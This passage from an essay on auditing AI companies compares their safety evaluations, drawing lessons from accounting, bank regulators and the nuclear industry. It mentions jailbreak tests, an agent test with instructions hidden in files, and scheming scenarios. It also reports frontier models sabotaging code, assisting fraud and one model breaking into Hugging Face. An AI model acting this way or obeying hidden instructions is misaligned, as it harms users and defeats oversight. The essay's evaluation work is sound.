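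OpenAI wrote that it was not aiming for an exact comparison, because it had different access to the two companies' models and knew its own far better. It also warned that its test conditions were deliberately difficult, so the results did not directly represent how models misbehave in real use. That limits what readers can learn from the results about everyday risk, but it doesn't make the comparison unfair, since an artificial test can be equally hard for every model.

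The origin of the tests is a bigger problem. OpenAI's testers found the prompts for the instruction test by attacking OpenAI's own models, then tried them on Claude. The prompts were chosen because they had beaten an OpenAI model, which put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage and left weaknesses specific to Claude unexamined. OpenAI acknowledged that Claude's good result was expected for this reason. It had also developed almost all the scheming scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models, although the two companies' models scored about the same on those. An auditor could avoid this bias by searching equally hard for attacks on every company's models and pooling the attacks it finds.

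### What the auditor has to keep equal

Testers can also produce a gap by accident. In late 2024, government institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore all tested Llama-3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. According to Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), their results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, differed by more than five percentage points, even though all three had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. When the institutes compared code and transcripts, they found that their software picked the final answer out of the model's text in different ways, and that they had set different limits on how much the model could write. After they corrected for this, Singapore's result rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, compared with 94.8% for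 the UK and 96.4% for the US. If each institute had tested a different company's model, readers would have mistaken the original gap for a difference between the companies.

The auditor has to identify the exact model, because one product name can cover several versions. The institutes list the version, the hosting service and quantisation (storing a model's numbers less precisely so that it needs less computing power) among the details that can change a result. Older versions can also become unavailable. METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) moved to new tasks and new testing software, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the rest were no longer publicly available, some would have needed a different setup for using tools, and others had been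 too weak at release to affect the trend. The new estimates mostly fell within the old margins of error, but an auditor who improves a test may not be able to run it again on last year's models.

Elicitation is harder to equalise. The three institutes also gave Llama a reading test, SQuAD2.0, which includes questions with no answer in the text, and this time they deliberately used different prompts. Llama scored 73.3 with the UK's basic instructions and 77.5 with Singapore's. The US team asked for step-by-step reasoning, spent extra time improving its prompts and got 82.7. An auditor who worked that hard on one company's model and gave another the basic prompt would create a gap of almost ten points. The effect can be larger with agents, AI systems that take a series of actions on their own. Testers give them scaffolds, software that lets a model use tools or split up a task. In late 2024,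 the best scaffolds raised average success on a set of programming tasks by almost 40%, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025).

One remedy is to use the same prompt and scaffold for every model. This is easy to check, but it can favour the model whose developer works in a similar style. OpenAI ran into a version of this problem in a test where the model had to tutor a student in maths without giving away the answer. OpenAI's models accept a "developer message", an extra layer of instructions that Claude lacked. With it, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75. OpenAI left these results out of the main comparison so that every model worked under the same conditions. That was reasonable, but for a business that uses the developer message, GPT-4.1 follows instructions better than the comparison shows.

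Alternatively, the auditor can put equal effort into each model by giving it the same number of expert hours and letting the experts adapt their prompts and methods. This comes closer to measuring what each model can do, though it depends on the experts knowing every model equally well, and a company's own staff will always know its model best. The auditor could invite every developer to suggest improvements by the same deadline. It is best to publish the results from both identical prompts and equal effort, so that readers can see whether the ranking changes.

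An auditor could find a large difference between models or almost none, depending on whether the models can look things up. OpenAI ran its factual questions without web access. It found that current models do so well with browsing that the questions become almost trivial. Without browsing, the Claude models often declined to answer, while OpenAI's models nearly always tried, and got more answers right and more wrong. The ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for o3 and the Claude models.

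The computing budget includes how long a model may reason and how many attempts it gets. A model that succeeds on one attempt in ten has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, so the auditor must give every model the same number of attempts and count them in the same way. More reasoning doesn't always help. In the tutoring test, Sonnet 4 with reasoning switched off did far better than Opus 4 with it on. Since the auditor can't predict whether more reasoning will help or hurt, the safest course is to run each model at several budgets.

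An auditor needs safeguards off to learn what a thief could do with a stolen model, and needs them on to learn what a customer could do. Safeguards can rarely be switched off completely, because a developer can remove outside filters for a test but the model may still refuse requests as it was trained to. If the scoring software counts those refusals as failed attempts, a cautious model looks incapable. An auditor can also mistake inability for caution. OpenAI saw the Claude models resist some attacks translated into less common languages such as Guarani, apparently because they hadn't understood the request. The auditor has to read the transcripts to find out whether a model refused the task or was unable to do it.

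When models are tested with safeguards on, the useful measure is how much work it takes to break those safeguards. The AI Security Institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, so whether a model can be broken doesn't distinguish between them. The institute also found a fortyfold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart.

Even identical scoring can treat companies unequally. OpenAI used a program to grade the jailbreak test, then checked many of the errors by hand. It concluded that the grader caused most of Claude's small deficit against o3 and o4-mini. The grader tended to misjudge answers that redirected a request instead of bluntly refusing it, and the Claude models gave more of these. In one example, a landlord asked how to hide a wish to discriminate against tenants. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which refused, and failed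 Opus 4, which had listed only lawful criteria for choosing tenants. An auditor can check for this bias by having people mark a sample of each company's answers and calculating the grader's error rate for each company.

### Joint tests by government institutes

The same network of institutes, since renamed, has run larger exercises. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one carried out by members from eight countries and the European Commission. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led those on cyberattacks with help from the EU's AI Office, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

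To test two models on fraud and leaks, the institutes took 158 tasks, mostly from public test sets, and translated them from English into eight other languages. In some of the original sets, a language model generated the software tools' replies during the test, so two agents could take the same action and get different replies. The institutes wrote the tools by hand to prevent this.

The test also needed a definition of safe behaviour. An agent passed the malicious requests by refusing them. Other tasks were harmless but hid a malicious instruction in a file, and the agent failed if it obeyed the instruction or refused the whole task. In a third group, the request was vague or carried a risk the user hadn't noticed, such as a password among some posts to publish. A model that refused everything would therefore do well on the malicious requests and badly on the rest, which is sensible. But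 an agent also failed the vague tasks if it couldn't use the tools, so a low score could mean that a model was unsafe or only that it was bad at using tools.

Two other models acted as judges, and people then marked the same transcripts. Seah and colleagues define the discrepancy rate as the share of tasks on which a judge and a person disagreed about pass or fail, excluding tasks the person could not classify. People also disagree with each other, and in a follow-up project, *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks*, the Singapore AI Safety Institute attributes some inconsistencies between human and automated scoring to differing opinions about a task and its context. The exercise can't be used to compare companies, because the institutes did not name the models and were mainly studying their own methods.

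Some tests from 2026 do name them. In July, the UK and US institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with other models on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a complete working attack. The institutes report 95% confidence intervals, which readers need to tell a real difference from chance. These intervals don't account for testers knowing one model better than another.

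*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes researchers from Anthropic and the UK institute, uses case studies instead. It describes frontier models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud, among other failures. A case study can prove that a failure is possible, but to compare companies, an auditor would have to run each scenario many times on every company's model and avoid choosing scenarios because one of the models had failed them.

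Coverage is a weakness of all these tests. METR reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it has limited capacity and measures some models late or not at all. The UK institute depends on developers for early access. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and that Anthropic had declined to submit one for the second time in a month. The institute has studied more than 30 frontier systems and usually runs each task ten times, so it probably has better material for a comparison than anyone else outside the companies, but it says its public trends report is not meant to compare particular models or developers.

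In the United States, outsiders can't check whether the government treats companies equally. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had not released the framework when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The administration later declined to hand over key documents about the framework, despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

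### Measuring how far two assessors agree

A common test does not involve the companies' own assessors, but their judgement still matters because each company decides for itself whether its model has crossed a threshold. To compare the assessors' judgement, the auditor needs a measure of agreement, which accounting research provides.

De Franco, Kothari and Verdi (2011), in *The Benefits of Financial Statement Comparability*, treat a firm's accounting system as a function that turns economic events into financial statements. Two firms have comparable systems if the same events would lead to similar statements. No two firms live through the same events, so the measure takes three steps:

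1. For each firm, use the last 16 quarters to estimate the line that best predicts its earnings from the return on its shares. The return stands in for everything that happened to the firm that quarter.
2. Put the first firm's returns into both firms' lines. This gives the earnings each system would have reported for the same events.
3. Average the absolute differences between the two predictions over the 16 quarters and put a minus sign in front.

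In symbols, where E₁ and E₂ are the two predictions for a quarter:

comparability = −(1/16) × Σ |E₁ − E₂|

A result of zero means perfect agreement, and a more negative number means less agreement. The method uses only outputs, so nobody has to list the firms' accounting choices or decide how much each one matters. Two firms may value their inventory by different rules and still report the same profit when prices and quantities are steady, and the difference in rules then does not matter to someone reading the accounts.

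Analysts seem to benefit from comparability. De Franco and colleagues found that a one standard deviation increase in comparability was associated with earnings forecasts that were about 23% more accurate and 27% less spread out. They caution that another factor, such as how innovative a firm is, could explain both the comparability and the better forecasts, and that analysts may themselves push firms towards comparable methods. They looked only at earnings, not the balance sheet.

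AI auditors don't need the estimated lines, because two companies can test the same model. Suppose Company A and Company B each score five models for dangerous hacking ability on a scale from 0 to 100, and both treat a score of 65 or more as dangerous.

| Model | Company A | Company B | Difference | Dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 30 | 10 | Both say no |
| 2 | 35 | 40 | 5 | Both say no |
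| 3 | 50 | 50 | 0 | Both say no |
| 4 | 65 | 60 | 5 | A says yes, B says no |
| 5 | 80 | 70 | 10 | Both say yes |

The differences add up to 30 and average 6, so comparability is −6. Both companies rank the models in the same order and give them an average score of 50. Yet Company A would have to strengthen its safeguards for the fourth model, while Company B could release it as it is. So even a shared threshold, which real company policies lack, doesn't guarantee the same decision.

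Company B's scores are two-thirds as far from 50 as Company A's, so a score of 65 at A corresponds to 60 at B. If B lowered its threshold to 60, the two companies would agree on all five models. An auditor could not learn this from the figure of −6. If a Company C scored every model six points higher than A did, its comparability with A would also be −6, but A and C would classify every model alike. Alongside the average, an auditor should publish how often two companies reach different decisions, which here is one time in five.

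### Thirty-two banks judge the same borrowers

Bank regulators have tried this on a large scale. A bank must hold capital in proportion to its assets, with riskier assets counting for more, and many large banks use their own models to decide how risky each asset is. A bank whose model underestimates risk looks safer than it is. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, therefore wanted to know how much of the variation between banks came from their models.

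For the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (July 2013), 32 banks from 13 jurisdictions estimated how likely borrowers on a shared list were to default and how much a lender would lose if they did. The list covered 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 companies. Each bank rated only some of them, and the committee mostly used borrowers that at least four banks had rated.

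The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but differed on how risky they were, much as in the invented example. For many governments, the middle half of the banks' estimates of the loss after a default spanned 25 to 35 percentage points. The committee then calculated how each bank's capital ratio would change, starting from 10%, if it replaced its own risk weights with the group's median. For 22 of the 32 banks the ratio moved by less than one percentage point, but at the extremes it fell by 2.2 points or rose by 1.8. For the bank with the largest fall, 10 of capital against 100 of risk-weighted assets became 10 against about 128, a ratio of 7.8%.

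Some banks also gave lower default estimates to borrowers from their own region. AI companies might be similarly biased towards their own models, and an auditor could only detect this by having several companies assess each model.

Supervisors visited 12 of the banks to find out why their numbers differed. Several of the outlier banks had applied data on medium-sized businesses to very large ones, and others had used expert judgement where they had too few defaults to learn from. The committee warned that an outlier's estimates were not necessarily wrong. AI companies have even less evidence to use, since the catastrophes their policies describe haven't happened.

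Later that year the Basel Committee repeated the exercise with invented portfolios of traded assets. In its *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) on market risk, 17 banks calculated the capital they would need for identical positions. For the two most diversified portfolios, the standard deviation was between 24% and 30% of the mean. When the committee removed differences in three technical choices, including how many years of market data each bank used, the spread in one of the main risk measures shrank by about a third. The rest came from differences in the histories of profit and loss that the banks had calculated for the same portfolios. Agreeing on the visible settings is likely to help AI auditors too, but most of the disagreement may have other causes.

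The Basel Committee's *Second report on risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2016) extended the work to loans to households and small businesses, using data from 35 banks. The committee has put off further comparisons until banks have fully adopted its newer rules, according to its *RCAP Thematic assessments*.

### What an AI version would need

The exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a common-model exercise, because both companies tested OpenAI's models. But they used different tests for different behaviours, so nobody could compare their scores directly. The three institutes that tested Llama produced comparable scores, but none of them has to decide whether to release a model.

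An AI version would need several models, ranging from harmless to dangerous. If the test used only the third model in the invented example, Companies A and B would seem to agree perfectly. Models that anyone can download are the easiest choice, since no company has to hand an unreleased system to a rival. But they lag behind closed models. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute, citing outside data, put the gap at four to eight months. To cover the highest levels of danger, an auditor would have to host closed models itself and give the companies' assessors supervised access.

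Each company would then apply its own procedure from start to finish, including its tests, elicitation and expert judgement. It would report each model's score, whether the model crosses the company's threshold, and which safeguards the company would require. The companies should commit to their methods and submit their answers before they see anyone else's. The institutes that tested Llama proposed registering methods in advance for a similar reason. Repeated runs would show how much each company's own results vary, which limits how closely two companies' results can agree.

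Two companies with a comparability of zero may have missed the same danger, so agreement between their results doesn't show that the results are accurate. The auditor should therefore include at least one model whose abilities it has already studied in depth. It should also visit the outliers to learn what they did differently, as the bank supervisors did, because an outlier will sometimes be the only company that elicited the model's abilities properly.

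If the companies disagree badly, a regulator may want to impose one method on all of them, but doing so has drawbacks. In a theoretical model of accounting, Fang, Iselin and Zhang (2017) show that common methods let readers learn about one firm from another's reports but make each firm's own report less precise. The Basel Committee also considers some diversity desirable, because banks that all model risk in the same way could make the financial system less stable. In AI, a single compulsory test would leave every company with the same blind spots. It would be better for every company to run a small common test in the same way, alongside whatever tests it thinks best for its own models.

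## Handling confidential evidence from competing companies

An auditor can run a common test on released models without much help from the companies that made them. The rest of a comparative audit depends on material that companies keep from the public and guard even more closely from each other. The auditor has to collect similar evidence from rival companies, compare it, and publish enough to inform readers without revealing one company's secrets to another.

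### What the auditor needs from every company

Each kind of evidence can mislead in its own way if one company shares more of it than another.

| Evidence | What the auditor can learn | How unequal access misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | What the company's staff, or a thief, could do today | The auditor compares one company's newest model with another's older one |
| Training and computing records | How fast abilities are growing, and whether training taught a model to pass safety tests | The company that shares its records seems to be moving faster |
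| Incident records | How models misbehave in real work | The company with the fullest log seems to have the worst models |
| Governance papers | Who approved a release, when, and on what evidence | A final memo shows agreement where the drafts would show a dispute |
| Interviews | Whether staff do what the documents describe | Managers picked by one company give a tidier account than engineers picked by the auditor at another |

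Suppose Company A gives the auditor its full incident log, which lists 40 occasions in the past year when a model exceeded its instructions. Company B provides a summary of the five it considers serious. If the auditor publishes both numbers, Company A looks worse because it disclosed more, and it will probably send a summary next year. The auditor could instead apply Company B's definition of "serious" to Company A's log, which might leave four incidents, and tell readers that nobody outside Company B has checked how it chose its five.

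The auditor should compare companies only on evidence that all of them supplied, and report anything extra separately. This lets the most secretive company limit what the auditor can compare, but the auditor can partly make up for that by publishing a list of the requests each company refused. Readers can learn something about a company from what it refused to share, and disclosing a refusal rarely reveals a trade secret.

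### METR's exercise with four companies

METR has come closest to doing this across the industry. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for September to November announced a plan to assess the risk of humans losing control of AI at each company in turn, then combine the results into a public assessment of the whole industry. The pilot ran in February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) advised METR on structuring the pilot and negotiating the agreements. METR takes no payment for such work, according to its page *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies give it access to models and credit for running them.

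For its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, METR got access to each company's most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how staff used those models. Companies also reported incidents to METR privately. METR added evidence from six benchmarks, four of which it had built, and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. It also noted where evidence it would have expected was missing.

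The main innovation was to examine companies at regular intervals instead of one model at each release. A company's staff may use a model for months before its release. METR asked what AI agents inside a company could do during a given period, so it covered every model in use there, whether or not the company planned to release it. METR reports that this breadth and the depth of its access let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. This is METR's judgement of its own work, but it is consistent with Brundage and colleagues' argument for auditing whole companies.

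The exercise is less informative about how the four companies differ, because METR's headline conclusions are about agents at "AI companies" in general. METR also examined Anthropic more deeply than the progress report describes for the others, since one of its researchers spent weeks working inside the company with access to internal systems. If METR had ranked the companies, Anthropic could have placed lower because of faults that nobody had the chance to look for elsewhere. Pooling the findings avoided that unfairness, but the resulting assessment of the industry falls short of a comparative audit because readers cannot tell from it which company is safer.

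### Safeguards for collecting and reporting secrets

The simplest safeguard is to send every company the same written request, with the same definitions and cut-off date. METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" before GPT-5's release in 2025. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for June to August records that the answers made METR more confident that its test results weren't misleading. If several companies answered the same checklist, the auditor could compare their answers and see who had skipped a question. Identical requests also protect secrets, because a question written for one company can reveal what the auditor has seen at another. If an auditor asks only Company B about an unusual training method, Company B may guess that Company A uses it.

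Separate teams within the auditing organisation limit how much any one person can leak. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public material to material that only one project team may see. When a company gives METR an unreleased model, staff assign it an animal codename such as "playful-panda" and call its maker the "playful-panda lab", even among colleagues who know the company's name. Only the researchers on that evaluation can run the model and read its output. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews.

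METR's rules also cover less obvious leaks. A calendar entry on a meeting-room display can reveal a project. If staff deny having access to one company's new model but decline to comment on another's, listeners can infer that they have access to the second. METR also warns staff about betting on public prediction markets when they may have inside knowledge. Staff may say publicly that one company's model did better than another's in METR's tests, but they should not claim that no company has anything close to a given ability, because listeners might read this as a hint about unreleased models.

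Using separate teams makes comparison difficult, though, because nobody sees the evidence from both Company A and Company B. Each team could score the company it audits on a common form, then give the completed form to a small comparison group without the underlying records. The group will sometimes need to see the original records, for example when two teams seem to have applied a criterion differently. The auditor should then log who viewed which records.

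Companies may refuse to let some records leave their premises. Brundage and colleagues suggest that part of the auditing team could read them on site under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement, or that an AI system could summarise what is too sensitive to share directly. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR employees workspace and company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls this "employee-like access" and says the aim is for evaluators to understand the company's systems as well as the company does.

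On-site reading makes comparison harder because the auditor can never read two companies' documents side by side. An auditor who reads Company A's records in March and Company B's in June has to rely on notes, and may judge more strictly the second time. Filling in the common form before leaving each site would help. The comparison may also be less reliable if each company uses its own AI model to summarise its records, since one model may leave out more than the other.

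Each company should then get a private report of everything the auditor found at that company. Brundage and colleagues want boards, executives and sometimes regulators to see the full version, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. The company should be able to correct factual errors but have no power over the conclusions.

Pooled findings can still reveal information about individual companies. Suppose four companies take an average of 10 minutes to stop a model that their monitors have flagged, and the auditor publishes only the average. Company A knows that its own time is 4 minutes, so it can work out that the other three total 36 minutes and average 12. If the audit covered only two companies and the average were the same, Company A could work out that Company B took exactly 16 minutes. Because so few companies build frontier models, an auditor should publish a range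 or a plain description whenever an exact average would reveal a company's result.

Finally, readers need to know what the auditor left out. METR negotiates the right to disclose whether a company redacted anything and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. For GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato listed the redactions in an online comment: details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. He said none of them affected METR's conclusions, which makes this an easy case, since a reader who trusts METR loses very little.

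### When a company redacts the best evidence

The hard case came in November 2026. METR had spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). It wanted to know whether the company's internal capabilities were growing faster than before and how much of any increase came from AI.

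Anthropic showed METR far more than an outsider usually sees. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from METR's report that lists the evidence: measurements from several stages of training, the computing power used in each area, test scores of internal models, the company's own estimates of how much AI speeds up its work, forecasts for a future model, and staff interviews. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. METR acknowledged that the estimate may hold only for well-specified tasks that a computer can grade.

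According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but it could not describe some redactions clearly without revealing what they covered.

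Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable concern, because METR was studying what makes AI research go faster, and a precise account of that could show other developers how to speed up. A report meant to warn the public about acceleration might then add to it. But the same redactions protected Anthropic's commercial lead while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and an outsider cannot tell how much each motive mattered. Anthropic doesn't claim that safety is the only reason for secrecy, and in its update on evaluators it describes information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive.

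Readers lose more from a redaction when the missing evidence is ambiguous. If every expert would interpret a document the same way, a trusted summary is nearly as good as the document. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Chan and Huamani report that METR's own staff disagreed about some of it. Outside scientists might have taken either side, but they could not see the evidence.

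Redaction also makes it harder to compare Anthropic with other companies. METR lists only two risk assessment exercises on its website, the four-company pilot and this one, so no other company has gone through the same examination. If a second company went through it and redacted less, its report would contain more alarming detail even if both companies were accelerating at the same rate. An auditor could reduce this problem by agreeing with all the companies, before work starts, on which categories of information they may redact, and by publishing the same kind of table of redactions for each.

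Some of the missing evidence could still reach people who can act on it. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, but supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A regulator who received full reports on several companies could compare them without publishing anything, though the public would then have to trust the regulator as well as the auditor.

### How a lesson can pass between competitors

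An auditor who has seen a good safeguard at Company A will want Company B to adopt it. The quickest way is to advise Company B privately. METR already advises companies on their safety policies, and such advice can be specific to one company's systems. But an auditor who recommends a safeguard with unusual confidence may reveal that a competitor has made it work. The safest advice draws on public documents, the auditor's own experiments, or practices that Company A has agreed to share.

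Alternatively, the auditor can tell everyone about a pattern without naming the companies involved. A finding such as "At two of the four companies, the people who could stop a release also had sales targets" gives all four a reason to check whether they have the problem. This works best for organisational faults, which are much the same everywhere. A technical fault may be so specific to one company's product that readers could identify the company anyway.

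Shared standards take longer to write but don't require any company to reveal its secrets. METR staff contributed to two, STREAM and AEF-1. STREAM sets out what a company should disclose to show that its tests are rigorous, and so far covers mainly chemical and biological weapons. AEF-1 covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. Both concern how people report and examine safety work, so a company could meet them in full and still not know how a rival keeps its models under control.

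Cotra wants investigators to publish their evidence so that companies can try out each other's methods. She doubts that sharing it privately would work as well. Sharing such detail privately is very hard "socially and legally", she writes, and programmes for doing so have already had difficulties. Researchers at AI companies learn about one another's methods from papers, system cards and risk reports, but these rarely contain enough detail to be much help.

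She gives two further reasons for publishing. Scientists outside the industry could join the discussion, and they would probably strike a different balance between speed and safety, because a catastrophe would harm them but they would gain much less than company staff from faster progress. Publication also exposes the auditor to criticism. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody else can tell whether the investigation was thorough or went easy on the company.

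Cotra accepts that there are limits. When METR investigated how an OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, it published its methods but not its prompts or code. She thinks a careful reader of that report could still interpret the evidence about as well as she can. Readers of the November report on Anthropic could not do this, although METR wrote it only weeks after her essay. How much a company will let others see seems to depend on the subject. An account of a past break-in mostly helps other companies avoid one, while an account of how to speed up AI research helps them compete. I therefore expect companies to learn much more from published evidence about incidents and safeguards than about capabilities.

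### Competition law, leaks and copied mistakes

Competition law is meant to stop rivals from coordinating their prices, output or product launches. In the United States and the European Union, companies can break it by passing sensitive information to each other through a go-between. An auditor of several AI companies could become that go-between without intending to, since a safety audit collects release dates, computing capacity and forecasts for future models.

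Safety advice can raise the same problem when it affects which products companies release, or when. Suppose an auditor tells each of four companies that the other three would delay their next model if it did too, and all four delay. The delay may be necessary for safety, but it also looks like an agreement to hold back products, and a good motive is not an automatic defence. An auditor lowers the risk by choosing the criteria independently, not passing on commercial plans, and letting each company decide alone how to respond. If safety does require a joint delay, the companies will probably need a government to order or authorise it.

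Even a careful auditor is a target, because attackers who want several companies' secrets could try to break into one small non-profit instead of four well-defended companies. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from that year. In March, attackers stole a key for running public models and used a large amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security. An auditor can reduce the damage from a break-in by leaving records at the companies and deleting what it no longer needs.

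A shared auditor can spread errors as well as secrets. If one organisation advises every company on its safety policy, all of them may adopt the same bad idea. If that organisation also assesses the companies, it may report that the industry is doing well because they all follow its advice. An accident could be the first sign that the advice was wrong. Cotra's version of learning offers some protection, because each company tries a method on its own systems before relying on it, and if the method fails at one company, the others have a warning. An auditor should also tell companies whether a recommendation rests on evidence or is only common practice, and should let someone else assess policies that it helped to write.

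### What the nuclear industry did

American nuclear utilities have shared safety information through a common inspector for more than forty years. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Membership is voluntary, but every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). The utilities fund INPO, and their chief executives sit on its board. It has about 300 staff and another 60 or so on loan from the industry, according to an interview with one of its executives (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*).

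Teams visit each plant for a peer review, in which people who have run reactors judge how others run theirs. When they find a serious gap, INPO documents it and its causes as an "area for improvement" and works with the plant to close it. Between visits, INPO monitors data on equipment, power output and unplanned events, and pays closer attention to plants that are doing worse. Just under 70% of plants are in the category that needs the least attention. INPO also writes reports on accidents and near-misses so that other plants can prevent similar events.

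A utility's head office can compare its own reactors with the rest of the industry using the same set of indicators. INPO also gives plants overall ratings, which it shares privately with the utilities' chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face peers who know about it. This system of comparison took a long time to build, and all the plants that INPO works with, including those abroad, have reported the same data only since about 2023.

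Insurance adds financial pressure. Camacho writes that insurers use INPO's practices as a key reference in deciding whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge. One member-owned insurer provides essentially all the property cover for US nuclear utilities, according to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024), so a utility that did badly would struggle to find a more lenient insurer.

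The United States has had no accident like Three Mile Island since INPO began. The government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), oversaw the same plants throughout, so it's unclear from this record how much of the credit belongs to INPO. But the NRC's chair told Camacho that INPO's inspections are "way more intrusive" than the government's, and a 1998 MIT study that modelled INPO's effect linked its work to fewer unexpected shutdowns. Place, the executive whom Gallier interviewed, told Camacho that even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so safer operation has often paid for itself.

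Utilities accepted this scrutiny because they expected to suffer from each other's accidents. NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* explains that they gave INPO the authority to press individual members for change because they recognised that any one utility's actions affect all of them. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, for example, damaged the prospects of nuclear power in the United States and led Germany to speed up its nuclear phase-out.

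This condition applies only partly to AI companies. A disaster caused by one company's model could lead to strict laws for all of them, and Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training after the incidents of 2026. But a smaller failure might send customers to a competitor. A company could reasonably hope to gain from most of its rivals' mistakes, which gives it less reason to help prevent them.

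AI companies also compete far more directly than established nuclear utilities, which mostly sell electricity in separate areas and run reactors that other firms designed. An engineer on loan from another utility therefore sees little that would help a competitor. In AI, peer inspection would mean OpenAI's engineers reading Anthropic's training records. When those two companies tested each other's models in 2025, they used public ones.

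INPO's arrangement has been harder to extend to new reactor companies, which compete on technology. They have designs to protect and investors to satisfy, and some would not talk to INPO until it negotiated non-disclosure agreements. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors was in INPO's programme for suppliers. One of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit to a system whose fit with smaller reactors was still unclear. These firms resemble AI companies much more than the old utilities do, and they are hesitating even though INPO can show them decades of results.

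INPO also knows more about good practice. Its inspectors draw on more than forty years of data from reactors that work in broadly similar ways, whereas methods for judging whether an AI system might escape human control are still experimental. The nuclear regulator can also act against a plant whose owner ignores advice, but the White House accord gives AI auditors no such support.

The link to insurance may be the easiest condition to create. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments quickly settle whether insurers may exclude AI risks from ordinary policies, and that public agencies buy frontier AI only from companies explicitly insured against those risks. An insurer that covered several developers would want to compare them before setting a price, and could refuse to cover a company that kept the auditor out. However, insurers would have few past losses to base premiums on, and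 the largest catastrophes could cost more than any of them could pay.

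## What a company's own assumptions can hide

An auditor with full access to a company's documents still sees mostly what its staff thought worth writing down. People rarely record what they all take for granted, for example that a safeguard is switched on or that a model's actions in a test cannot affect the outside world. If one of these assumptions is false, a safety argument can fail even though every recorded step is correct.

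### How an assumption drops out of sight

In May 2025 Anthropic began releasing models with filters meant to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not cover contractor chats for the next eleven months. Anthropic had not noticed the gap, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). After finding it, the company raised its estimate of the past risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low".

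Such a gap could last unnoticed. Suppose engineers at Company A install a filter, check that it works for customers, and correctly report that the model is protected. Six months later, a new group starts using the model through a route the filter does not cover. Hardly anyone in the group asks for anything dangerous, so nothing visible happens. Each month without an incident looks like evidence that the filter works, although the month would have passed the same way without it.

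The colleagues who might have asked about the new route all learned about the filter from the same engineers. Anyone who does ask is proposing to hold up a release to check something everyone assumes is true. Because the delay is certain and the benefit doubtful, people put off the question until after the release, when it seems even less urgent.

### Groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis made groupthink a subject of research in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972). He used the word for what happens when members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop judging the alternatives realistically. One of his main cases was the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba that President Kennedy and his advisers approved in 1961. Some advisers kept their doubts to themselves, and others took their silence for agreement. Janis thought groupthink was most likely when a close-knit group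 is under stress, hears little from outsiders, and has a leader who states a preference early.

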